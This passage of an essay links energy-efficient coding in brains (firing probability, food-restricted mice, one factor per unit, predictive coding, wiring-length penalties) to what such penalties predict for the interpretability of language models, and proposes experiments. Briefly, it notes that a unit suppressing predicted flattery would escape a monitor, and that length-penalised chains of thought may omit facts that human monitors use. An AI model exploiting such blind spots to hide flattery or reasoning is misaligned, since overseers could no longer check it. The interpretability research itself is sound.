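When a spike uses 100 times as much energy as silence, a neuron firing at the most energy-efficient probability conveys about a fifth as much information as one that fires half the time, but about two and a half times as much per unit of energy. The brain would therefore need about five such neurons to convey one bit, and together they would use less than half the energy of one neuron that fires half the time.

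The result extends to neurons with more than two responses. If response *i* costs *c* units, its best probability is

p(i) = 2^(−k × c)

where *k* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Costly symbols should be rare. The efficient languages in the section on private codes follow the same principle, since they save their long messages for rare meanings.

The value of *r* depends on what counts as an active neuron. In *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks*, *r* compares the energy used for signalling with fixed energy use, including that of supporting cells. For rodent neurons that fire four spikes per second when active, Attwell and Laughlin's energy budget implies an *r* of about 7.4 and a best *p* of about 0.20. With the corrected energy per spike, *r* falls to about 5 and the best *p* rises to 0.24. Lennie estimated that firing ten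 spikes in 200 milliseconds takes more than 100 times the energy a human neuron uses at rest, which makes the best fraction of active neurons about 3%.

This 3% gives the most information per unit of energy under Levy and Baxter's formula. It is about ten times the one neuron in 312 that can be busy at once under Lennie's budget, which limits the cortex's total energy use. If 3% of neurons were busy in every active area, that budget would allow only about a tenth of the cortex to be active at once.

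The formula also assumes noise-free responses, but real synapses often fail to transmit. *Efficient Neural Codes under Metabolic Constraints* develops a theory that includes both noise and energy. The well-known older prediction that neurons use every response level equally often is the theory's special case for unlimited energy.

Experimenters can test the general rule by counting spikes. If each spike uses the same amount of energy, an efficient neuron should have an exponential distribution of spike counts, in which each additional spike makes a count less likely by the same factor. Treves, Panzeri and colleagues (1999) tested this in a part of monkeys' visual cortex that responds to objects and faces. A statistical test rejected the exponential distribution in 84% of cases, but rejected a model based on fast and slow variation in the neurons' inputs in only 16%. The neurons transmitted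 information fairly efficiently, but they weren't optimal in the way the simple theory predicts.

### Communication and computation

An energy budget can also separate the energy used to work out a result from the energy used to send it. Levy and Calvert (2021) counted the summing of a neuron's inputs as computation, and the sending of spikes along axons and release of transmitter as communication. They estimated that the human cortex uses about 0.1 watts for computation and 35 times as much, 3.5 watts, for communication. The whole brain uses about 20 watts of glucose, so very little of its energy goes to computation in this sense.

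The ratio of communication energy to computation energy depends heavily on how the two are defined. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) also counted the movement of charge from the synapses to the place where a spike starts as communication. By that definition, communication used 99.998% of the energy, about 50,000 times as much as computation. The budget of Howarth and colleagues seems to suggest a larger share for computation, since half of signalling energy in the rodent cortex is used on the receiving side of synapses, where neurons collect their inputs. Different species and assumptions may explain some of the disagreement, but the factor of 35 is not a measured property of brains, unlike their glucose use.

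Sending even a single bit takes a lot of energy. In the blowfly's eye, sending one bit across one synapse uses more than 100,000 ATP molecules, according to work cited by Schreiber and colleagues (2002).

*Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* uses the factor of 35 to argue that the brain should favour a few neurons firing vigorously over many firing weakly. Its reasoning is that if communication takes a lot of energy, each active neuron should send enough information to justify the energy it uses. But if energy use depends only on the number of spikes, one neuron firing 50 spikes uses about as much energy as 50 neurons firing one spike each. The argument works only if becoming active takes energy beyond that used for the spikes themselves, and the energy budgets of Attwell and Laughlin and of Lennie don't include any such extra energy.

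### What food-restricted mice gave up

Most of this evidence consists of calculations about brains as they are. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, instead changed the energy supply. They fed male mice less for two to three weeks, until the mice weighed 85% of their normal weight, and compared them with mice that ate freely. All the mice ate until they were full before most recordings, so short-term hunger could not explain the results.

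The researchers recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex while awake mice watched films of natural scenes. In the food-restricted mice, the currents that excite these neurons were 29% smaller, so removing the sodium that these currents carry in took 29% less ATP. Imaging of ATP in other mice confirmed that the neurons used it more slowly. But food restriction didn't change how often the neurons fired.

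The neurons kept firing because of two compensating changes. Their electrical resistance rose by 22%, so a given current changed the voltage more, and their resting voltage moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the threshold for a spike. These changes also made it easier for random fluctuations to set off a spike. A neuron that responded best to vertical lines, for example, now fired more often for somewhat tilted lines. On average, neurons responded to a 32% wider range of angles.

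The loss affected only fine distinctions. A computer program using the neurons' activity could tell an outdoor scene from a scene inside the cage equally well in both groups, but it did worse with food-restricted mice when the scenes came from the same film. In another test, mice had to swim towards a pattern of stripes at a particular angle. The groups did equally well when the wrong pattern differed by 10 degrees. The food-restricted mice did worse at 7.5 degrees, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant at 5 degrees.

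Leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases, was low in the food-restricted mice. Ten days of leptin supplements restored the precision of their neurons even though their food was still restricted. So the brain seems to reduce its energy use in response to a signal about the body's reserves, not simply because it has run out of fuel. This may not apply to all mice. *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, a follow-up study, found no significant change in energy use or precision in the visual cortex of female mice, whose leptin had not fallen significantly either.

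These results support the general idea that precision requires energy, but not the more specific idea that a smaller energy supply makes a code sparser. The mice's neurons used less energy on each spike they received, and they fired at the same rate but became less selective. *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission* describes a similar strategy in a model, where weaker connections save energy that would otherwise be used to reduce the noise that neurons share. The 29% energy saving and the 32% loss of selectivity are in different units, so comparing them doesn't show whether the mice got more or less information per unit of energy.

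Padamsey and colleagues also measured only excitatory neurons in some layers of one area. Excitatory currents and spikes account for about 80% of the energy used for electrical signalling in grey matter, but the brain also uses energy for other processes, so its total energy use may have changed by more or less than 29%.

### Other reasons to fire rarely

Sparse firing could have evolved for memory and learning, with lower energy use as a side benefit. Suppose a network of 1,000 neurons stores each memory as a pattern of active neurons. If half the neurons are active in each pattern, two random patterns share about 250 neurons, or half of each pattern. If 3% are active, they share about one neuron out of 30. With so little overlap, learning something new changes few of the connections that an old memory depends on. David Marr argued similarly in 1969 about the cerebellum, a region that helps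 control movement. Attwell and Laughlin themselves note that sparse codes have computational advantages as well as saving energy.

The cerebellum is a useful test because it spends its energy differently. Howarth and colleagues calculate that it uses 54% of its signalling energy to maintain resting voltages, compared with 20% in the cerebral cortex. Its many tiny granule cells use 71% of their energy this way and only 10% on spikes. When staying silent uses more energy relative to firing, *r* is lower, and Levy and Baxter's formula gives a higher optimal firing rate. But Howarth and colleagues say the granule cells pass on information in a sparse code. If so, energy alone is a poor explanation for that code, and Marr's argument looks stronger. The evidence is limited, though, because there is no good measurement of how often granule cells fire on average.

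The difference between the two regions also means that no single value of *p* fits the whole brain. Even within the cerebellum, a large Purkinje cell uses about 62 times as much energy as a granule cell, and more than half of the Purkinje cell's energy goes to spikes. A theory based on the energy budget should therefore predict different codes for different cells, and researchers would need to know each cell's energy use to test it.

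Brains also have to economise on more than spikes. *Constrained Hebbian learning supports efficient representational allocation under structural constraints* points out that maintaining synapses takes energy and that space for wiring is limited. A code that saved spikes by using many more neurons could need more energy for upkeep than it saved. Levy and Baxter's formula includes the resting energy of the extra neurons, but not the space they take up or the connections needed to read them.

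### Why an efficient code need not have one neuron per concept

Giving each concept its own neuron usually wastes energy, even though only one neuron then has to fire. Attwell and Laughlin used a simple model to explain why. Suppose a brain has to represent 100 conditions, of which only one occurs at a time. With one neuron per condition, it needs 100 neurons. If two neurons fire for each condition, 15 neurons are enough, because there are 105 ways to choose two neurons from 15.

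Let *R* be the energy a neuron uses at rest and *A* the extra energy it uses when active. Representing 100 conditions with one neuron each takes 100*R* + *A*, while representing them with pairs drawn from 15 neurons takes 15*R* + 2*A*. For rodent neurons that fire four spikes per second when active, *A* is about 6.4*R* in the original budget, so pairs use about a quarter of the energy (27.8*R* instead of 106.4*R*). With 10,000 conditions, the best code that shares neurons between conditions would use 200 times less energy than one neuron per condition.

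Dedicating one neuron to each condition uses a lot of energy because almost all the neurons are idle at any moment and still have to maintain their resting voltage. This scheme uses the least energy only when active neurons fire so fast that a second active neuron's spikes would use more energy than all the idle neurons. In this model, the firing rate must exceed 60 spikes per second for 100 conditions and 600 for 1,000.

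The efficient code is sparse, with two of 15 neurons active, but its individual neurons are hard to interpret. Each neuron belongs to 14 of the 105 possible pairs, so someone who saw only one neuron fire would be left with up to 14 possible conditions and would need to know which other neuron was active to identify the right one.

The advantage of using pairs of neurons shrinks when several conditions can occur at once. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 together represent a dog, and neurons 3 and 4 represent a car. When both are present, all four neurons fire, but the same four would also fire for the two things represented by neurons 1 and 3 and by neurons 2 and 4. This ambiguity is similar to the interference that superposition causes in artificial networks. Giving each thing its own neuron avoids it, so a brain might do this for things that often occur together, even though it takes more energy.

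## What energy-limited coding predicts for artificial networks

Researchers can penalise an artificial network for activity or connections and see what code it learns, whereas they can't change how much energy a spike uses in a living brain. Theories of energy-limited coding predict that such penalties should make each unit represent one thing, silence units whose input the network has predicted, and group units into modules. Each prediction has held in small networks, but only under certain conditions, few of which language models meet.

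### One factor per unit

A factor is something that varies in the input, such as an object's colour or position. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, asked when the cheapest code gives each unit only one factor to represent. They borrowed three constraints from biology. Neurons can't fire at a negative rate, so no unit's activity may fall below zero. Activity costs energy, and so do connections. Training therefore minimises

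prediction error + penalty on squared activity + penalty on squared weights

with activity kept at or above zero. Without the penalty on weights, a network could shrink all its activity and make up for it with larger weights in the next layer.

Suppose two independent factors each vary evenly between −1 and 1. A unit that copies one factor needs a baseline of 1 to keep its activity from going negative. A unit that computes 0.8 times one factor minus 0.6 times the other can reach −1.4, so it needs a baseline of 1.4. A unit's energy use, measured as its average squared activity, is its variance plus its squared baseline. Two units that each copy one factor use a total of 2 × (0.33 + 1) = 2.67, while two mixed units that carry the same information use 2 × (0.33 + 1.96) = 4.59. If activity could be negative, neither pair would need a baseline. Both would use 0.67, so limiting energy would not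 favor separating the factors.

Whittington and colleagues proved that the code using the least energy separates independent factors if each unit's activity is a linear function of them. They also trained networks with one hidden layer on mixtures of six factors. Units specialised in single factors only when activity was nonnegative and both activity energy and weight energy were penalised. In deeper networks trained on nonlinear data, only the later layers separated the factors.

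The published proof left out the requirement that the code be linear, and the corrected version includes a nonlinear counterexample. One unit is active when the sum of two factors is positive, and another when it is negative. Two more units do the same for the difference between the factors. Every unit mixes both factors, yet the code uses half the energy of the best linear one because no unit needs a baseline. Giving each factor its own pair of such units would use the same energy, so the penalty on activity favors neither the readable code nor the mixed one. Most networks are nonlinear, so the case for readable units in them depends on experiments rather than the theorem.

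Whittington and colleagues found that an ordinary sparsity penalty, on either activity or weights, did not separate the factors. A sparsity penalty can favour mixing them. For example, if two units encode the two evenly varying factors above and their activity can be negative, their absolute activities sum to 1 on average when each unit encodes one factor. The average falls to 0.94 when one unit encodes the sum of the factors and the other encodes their difference, scaled to keep the same variance.

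It worked better for categories, only one of which can be present at a time. Both the sparsity penalty and the three constraints assigned separate categories to separate units. Features of text are usually absent, so they are more like categories than like factors that vary evenly. Attwell and Laughlin's argument against one neuron per condition doesn't apply here, because it depends on the energy that idle neurons use, and idle units add nothing to these penalties.

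When the method works, it makes a network easier to interpret, because a person can change one factor, see which units respond, and expect those units not to respond to the other factors.

### Combinations that never occur

Independence turned out to be a stricter condition than necessary. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, showed that the cheapest linear code depends mainly on which extreme values can occur together. For two uncorrelated factors, mixing them in one unit saves energy if

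(baseline of the mixed unit)² < sum of the squared baselines of two separate units

If both factors can be at −1 together, a unit that adds them needs a baseline of 2. Its squared baseline is 4, compared with 1 + 1 = 2 for separate units, so separation uses less energy. If the factors are never both very low, and their sum never falls below −1.2, the squared baseline of the mixed unit is only 1.44, so mixing uses less energy.

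In one dataset, removing a single data point from a corner of the range changed the best code from separate to mixed. In nonlinear networks, too, removing extreme combinations caused far more mixing than removing data from the middle or adding correlations that left the extremes in place.

This may explain two experiments on grid cells, neurons that map an animal's position. In one, the possible places for a reward stayed fixed all day, and the cells' maps warped towards them. In the other, rewards sometimes appeared at random places, and the cells continued to encode only position. Dorrell and colleagues trained networks to track both position and reward. The networks encoded position and reward in separate units as long as some rooms had randomly placed rewards, even though the two were still correlated.

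Many features of text are either present or absent, and usually absent. For two such features, the general inequality that Dorrell and colleagues derived means that separate units save energy only if the features sometimes occur together, and that the saving is proportional to how often they do. A penalty on activity might therefore separate "French" from "sarcastic", but it would do little to separate features that rarely occur together, such as "French" and "inside a Python loop". Those are the features that a network can most easily store in superposition. The theory also assumes perfect reconstruction. When Dorrell and colleagues let the network trade accuracy for energy, it ignored very rare combinations of features, and language has many of these.

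A unit that encodes one thing can also look mixed to someone who doesn't know what it encodes. In another simulation, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit encoded one object. An experimenter who knew of only two objects would have concluded that the units for the third responded to both known objects.

### Silence for what was expected

Predictive coding is the theory that the brain suppresses input it expects and passes on mainly what is surprising. Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, tested whether an energy penalty alone could produce this. They showed a network images of handwritten digits in counting order, starting from a random digit and going from 9 back to 0. Each of the 784 pixels fed one unit, and the units could also send signals to each other:

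total input to a unit = its pixel + signals from other units

Each unit's output was its total input, or zero if that was negative. The only training objective was to minimise the average absolute value of the total input. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and the other units send −0.7, the penalty falls from 0.8 to 0.1. The network can therefore lower its penalty by predicting the next digit and cancelling it out.

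The trained networks did this, and their predictions sharpened as the sequence went on. On average, about 17 units acted as prediction units, which tracked the sequence, and 552 as error units, which responded differently when a wrong digit interrupted it. When the researchers disabled the prediction units, the network still made a rough guess at the next digit but could no longer improve it over time. Disabling the same number of other units had little effect.

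The result depends on what the penalty covers. Ali and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on output alone. Strong, imprecise inhibition made these networks less active, but the extra signalling between units used more energy than the reduced activity saved. Adding a penalty on weights made their energy use competitive, but the inhibition stayed broad. An inactive unit in a network trained with an activity penalty therefore doesn't show that the network predicted its input.

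Prediction was also partly built into the experiment because, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge, minimising total input amounts to predicting the negative of the pixels. Training did not require the networks to divide into prediction and error units, but this division was much less marked with colour photographs. Those networks had 3,072 units, of which an average of about two were prediction units and 179 were error units.

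Later work extends the finding to other kinds of networks. In *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025) trained a network on a series of glimpses of a scene and signals about each eye movement. To save energy, the network learned to predict the next glimpse, which required converting eye positions into positions within the image. In *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025) found predictive properties in networks that communicate by spikes.

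In such a code, activity would show a reader what the network had failed to predict, but inactivity would be ambiguous, because a feature could be either absent or predicted. For example, if a model had learned to predict flattery in a certain kind of conversation, a unit that responded only to unpredicted flattery would stay inactive there, and someone monitoring that unit would miss the flattery. Feature absorption causes a similar problem in sparse autoencoders.

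### Penalising the length of connections

An ordinary penalty on weights doesn't depend on where units are. If two units in a layer swap places and keep all their connections, neither the output nor the penalty changes. In a brain, a longer axon takes up more space and uses more energy, so placing neurons that communicate a lot close together saves both.

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues built this into artificial networks in 2023. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023) reports that their system developed some characteristics and tactics similar to those of human brains. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, describe the method and extend it. They place 100 units on a grid in a box measuring 5 by 5 by 4 and add a penalty to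 the task error:

sum over all connections of |weight × distance × communicability|

Communicability measures how easily signals can travel between two units across all possible routes. In the task, a network receives the location of a goal in one corner of a grid and, after a delay, must select which of two options is closer to it. Networks that solved this task with over 90% accuracy were more modular than networks with an ordinary sparsity penalty, meaning that their units formed groups with many connections inside them and few between them. Sheeran and colleagues found the same in spiking networks that classified spoken digits. Longer connections also tended to be weaker, so a person could partly explain the wiring from the layout.

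Units in the modules could still respond to several variables at once. Sheeran and colleagues list this property, called mixed selectivity, among the brain-like features of the original networks. It is unsurprising, since the penalty affects where a unit's connections go, not what the unit encodes.

It is also unclear how the effect changes with scale. According to *Paying the price for reach* (2025), whether efficient wiring emerges depends on network size. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, networks first developed a structure based on the brain's geometry, then lost part of it as they learned their task.

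Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, had readability as their main aim. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, arranges each layer of a network along a line and minimises

prediction error + λ × sum of (|weight| × length)

plus a similar penalty on the constants added at each unit. Training can get stuck with two closely connected units far apart, so the method regularly swaps units within a layer if this shortens the connections. Swapping doesn't affect the output.

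In some cases, the finished network's structure matched the structure of the problem. When one output depended on two of the inputs and a second output on the other two, the network split into two parallel parts. When it had to calculate a distance, which is the square root of a sum of squares, a single unit in one layer closely tracked the sum. Performance usually dropped only slightly. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, but the error on the distance formula rose about tenfold from a very low level.

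Even a clear diagram can be hard to interpret. A network that added numbers and took the remainder after division by 59 had three visible modules, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Each module may therefore supply a necessary part of the answer. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters who correct each other's errors, but a majority vote should usually survive the loss of one voter. The final structure also changed noticeably when the researchers altered the starting weights by about a millionth.

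All these networks were small enough to train on a laptop within two hours. One was a two-layer transformer that had to infer a multiplier from an example. Its active units were easy to identify, but no single unit fully encoded the multiplier, and pairs of units represented it nonlinearly. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the method would work on large language models.

### What is different in a language model

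The theories of brain coding assume that an inactive neuron uses little energy. Standard chips usually use about as much energy on an inactive unit as on an active one, so in Levy and Baxter's formula *r* is close to 1, and the best firing probability is one half. The theories therefore give a reason to expect a sparse code in a language model only if its developer adds a penalty or a limit, or builds the model so that the hardware can skip whole blocks of work, as in mixture-of-experts models.

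The residual stream can also hold negative values, so it doesn't need a baseline to keep activity above zero. The argument for separate factors depends on that baseline. Rotating the residual vector leaves its squared length unchanged, so a penalty on squared activity would not favour one factor per dimension. The feed-forward units are better candidates, but many current models no longer use ReLU there. In Llama and Qwen models, for example, each unit multiplies two signals, and the product can be negative.

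Most language models also lack one of the three constraints that Whittington and colleagues needed for their theorem, because developers commonly penalise large weights but rarely penalise activity. The theorem requires at least as many units as factors, so it doesn't cover superposition.

A length penalty resembles an energy limit less than sparsity pressure does, because it applies to the model's output. A 500-token response receives the same penalty whether each token activated a tenth of the model's units or all of them. A length penalty therefore does not directly encourage units with single meanings, units that stay inactive when input is expected, or modules. It might even make activations harder to read. If a model internalises steps it used to write, it has to hold more intermediate results in the residual stream at once, which makes interference between them more likely.

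### Tests for sparsity pressure

The prediction about separate factors applies to models with non-negative units and penalties on both activity and weights, but not to all sparse models. Sparse weights alone did not separate factors in Whittington and colleagues' experiments, so Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers have small circuits for other reasons.

To test this prediction, researchers could train small language models with ReLU units on two sets of artificial stories. In one set, a speaker's mood and the topic would occur in every combination, some more often than others. The other set would leave out some combinations but have the same overall statistical dependence between mood and topic. For each set, researchers would train one model with the penalties and one without, with all models equally good at predicting text. If the penalties did not produce more single-purpose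 units on the complete set than on the incomplete one, the prediction would be wrong for language models.

The prediction about surprise applies if the penalty covers a unit's total input and the model can predict that input. In language models, unlike in the networks of Ali and colleagues, cancelling expected input conflicts with the task, because the model has to use each token to predict the next one and an expected word can still matter for that. For example, a model that cancelled out every expected "not" would soon misread its text.

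A suitable test would add the penalty to the feed-forward units of a small transformer and measure how strongly each token activates them. The prediction would fail if this activity followed the token's surprise (−log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token beforehand) no more closely than in an equally capable model without the penalty. *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* suggests a further check. A code that is efficient for one kind of data is inefficient for others, so activity should jump when the model meets an unfamiliar kind of text and fall again as the model trains on that text.

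Modules should appear only if the penalty increases with distance. A transformer's units have no natural positions, so the developer has to invent a layout. A fair comparison would use a second model with the same set of distances assigned to its connections at random, so that rearranging the units could not bring those that work together closer to each other. Both models would need equal accuracy and the same number of non-zero weights. Researchers would then describe what each group of units does and predict which abilities the model would lose without it. If their predictions were no better for the model with the invented layout, its modules would not have made it easier to understand.

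### Tests for length penalties

Levy and Baxter's principle that symbols that use more energy should be rarer carries over by analogy, with tokens in place of energy. A model under a length penalty should use its shortest wording for the steps it writes most often. Chaabouni and colleagues' networks did something similar once they were penalized for each symbol in a message. Ramji and colleagues' models used abstract tokens unevenly, which may be another example.

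Researchers could test this with problems that involve two equally difficult kinds of step, one ten times as common as the other. They would train some models with a length penalty and some without, then repeat the experiment with the frequencies reversed. The unpenalised models are essential for comparison because models get more practice at the common step with or without the penalty. The analogy would fail if the penalty did not shorten the common step by a larger proportion than the rare one.

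Predictive coding also has a counterpart in text. An efficient message leaves out information its receiver already has. The receiver of a chain of thought is the same model in its later forward passes, which can still access the prompt. Repeating a fact from the prompt therefore adds no information for the model, even if a human monitor would find it useful. This fits the medical questions on which penalised models stopped mentioning what most doctors choose, but it fits less well with the much shorter chains that still opened with the user's profile.

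The analogy fails when writing is part of the computation. In the shuffled-cups problem, each arrangement follows entirely from the one before, so an efficient message could omit it, but the model has to write it down to continue. Efficient coding theories describe how to send a result the sender already has, so they can't predict how many written steps a model needs to reach one.

The part of the prediction that still holds concerns facts the model can look up. Suppose a problem gives a price at the start that the model needs only in its last step. Researchers could train two models with a length penalty, one that can attend to the price throughout its reasoning and another that can attend to it only during the first few sentences. The first model should stop copying the price into its chain of thought, while the second should keep copying it. If both models copied the price equally often,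 then the ability to look up a fact would not explain what a length penalty removes.
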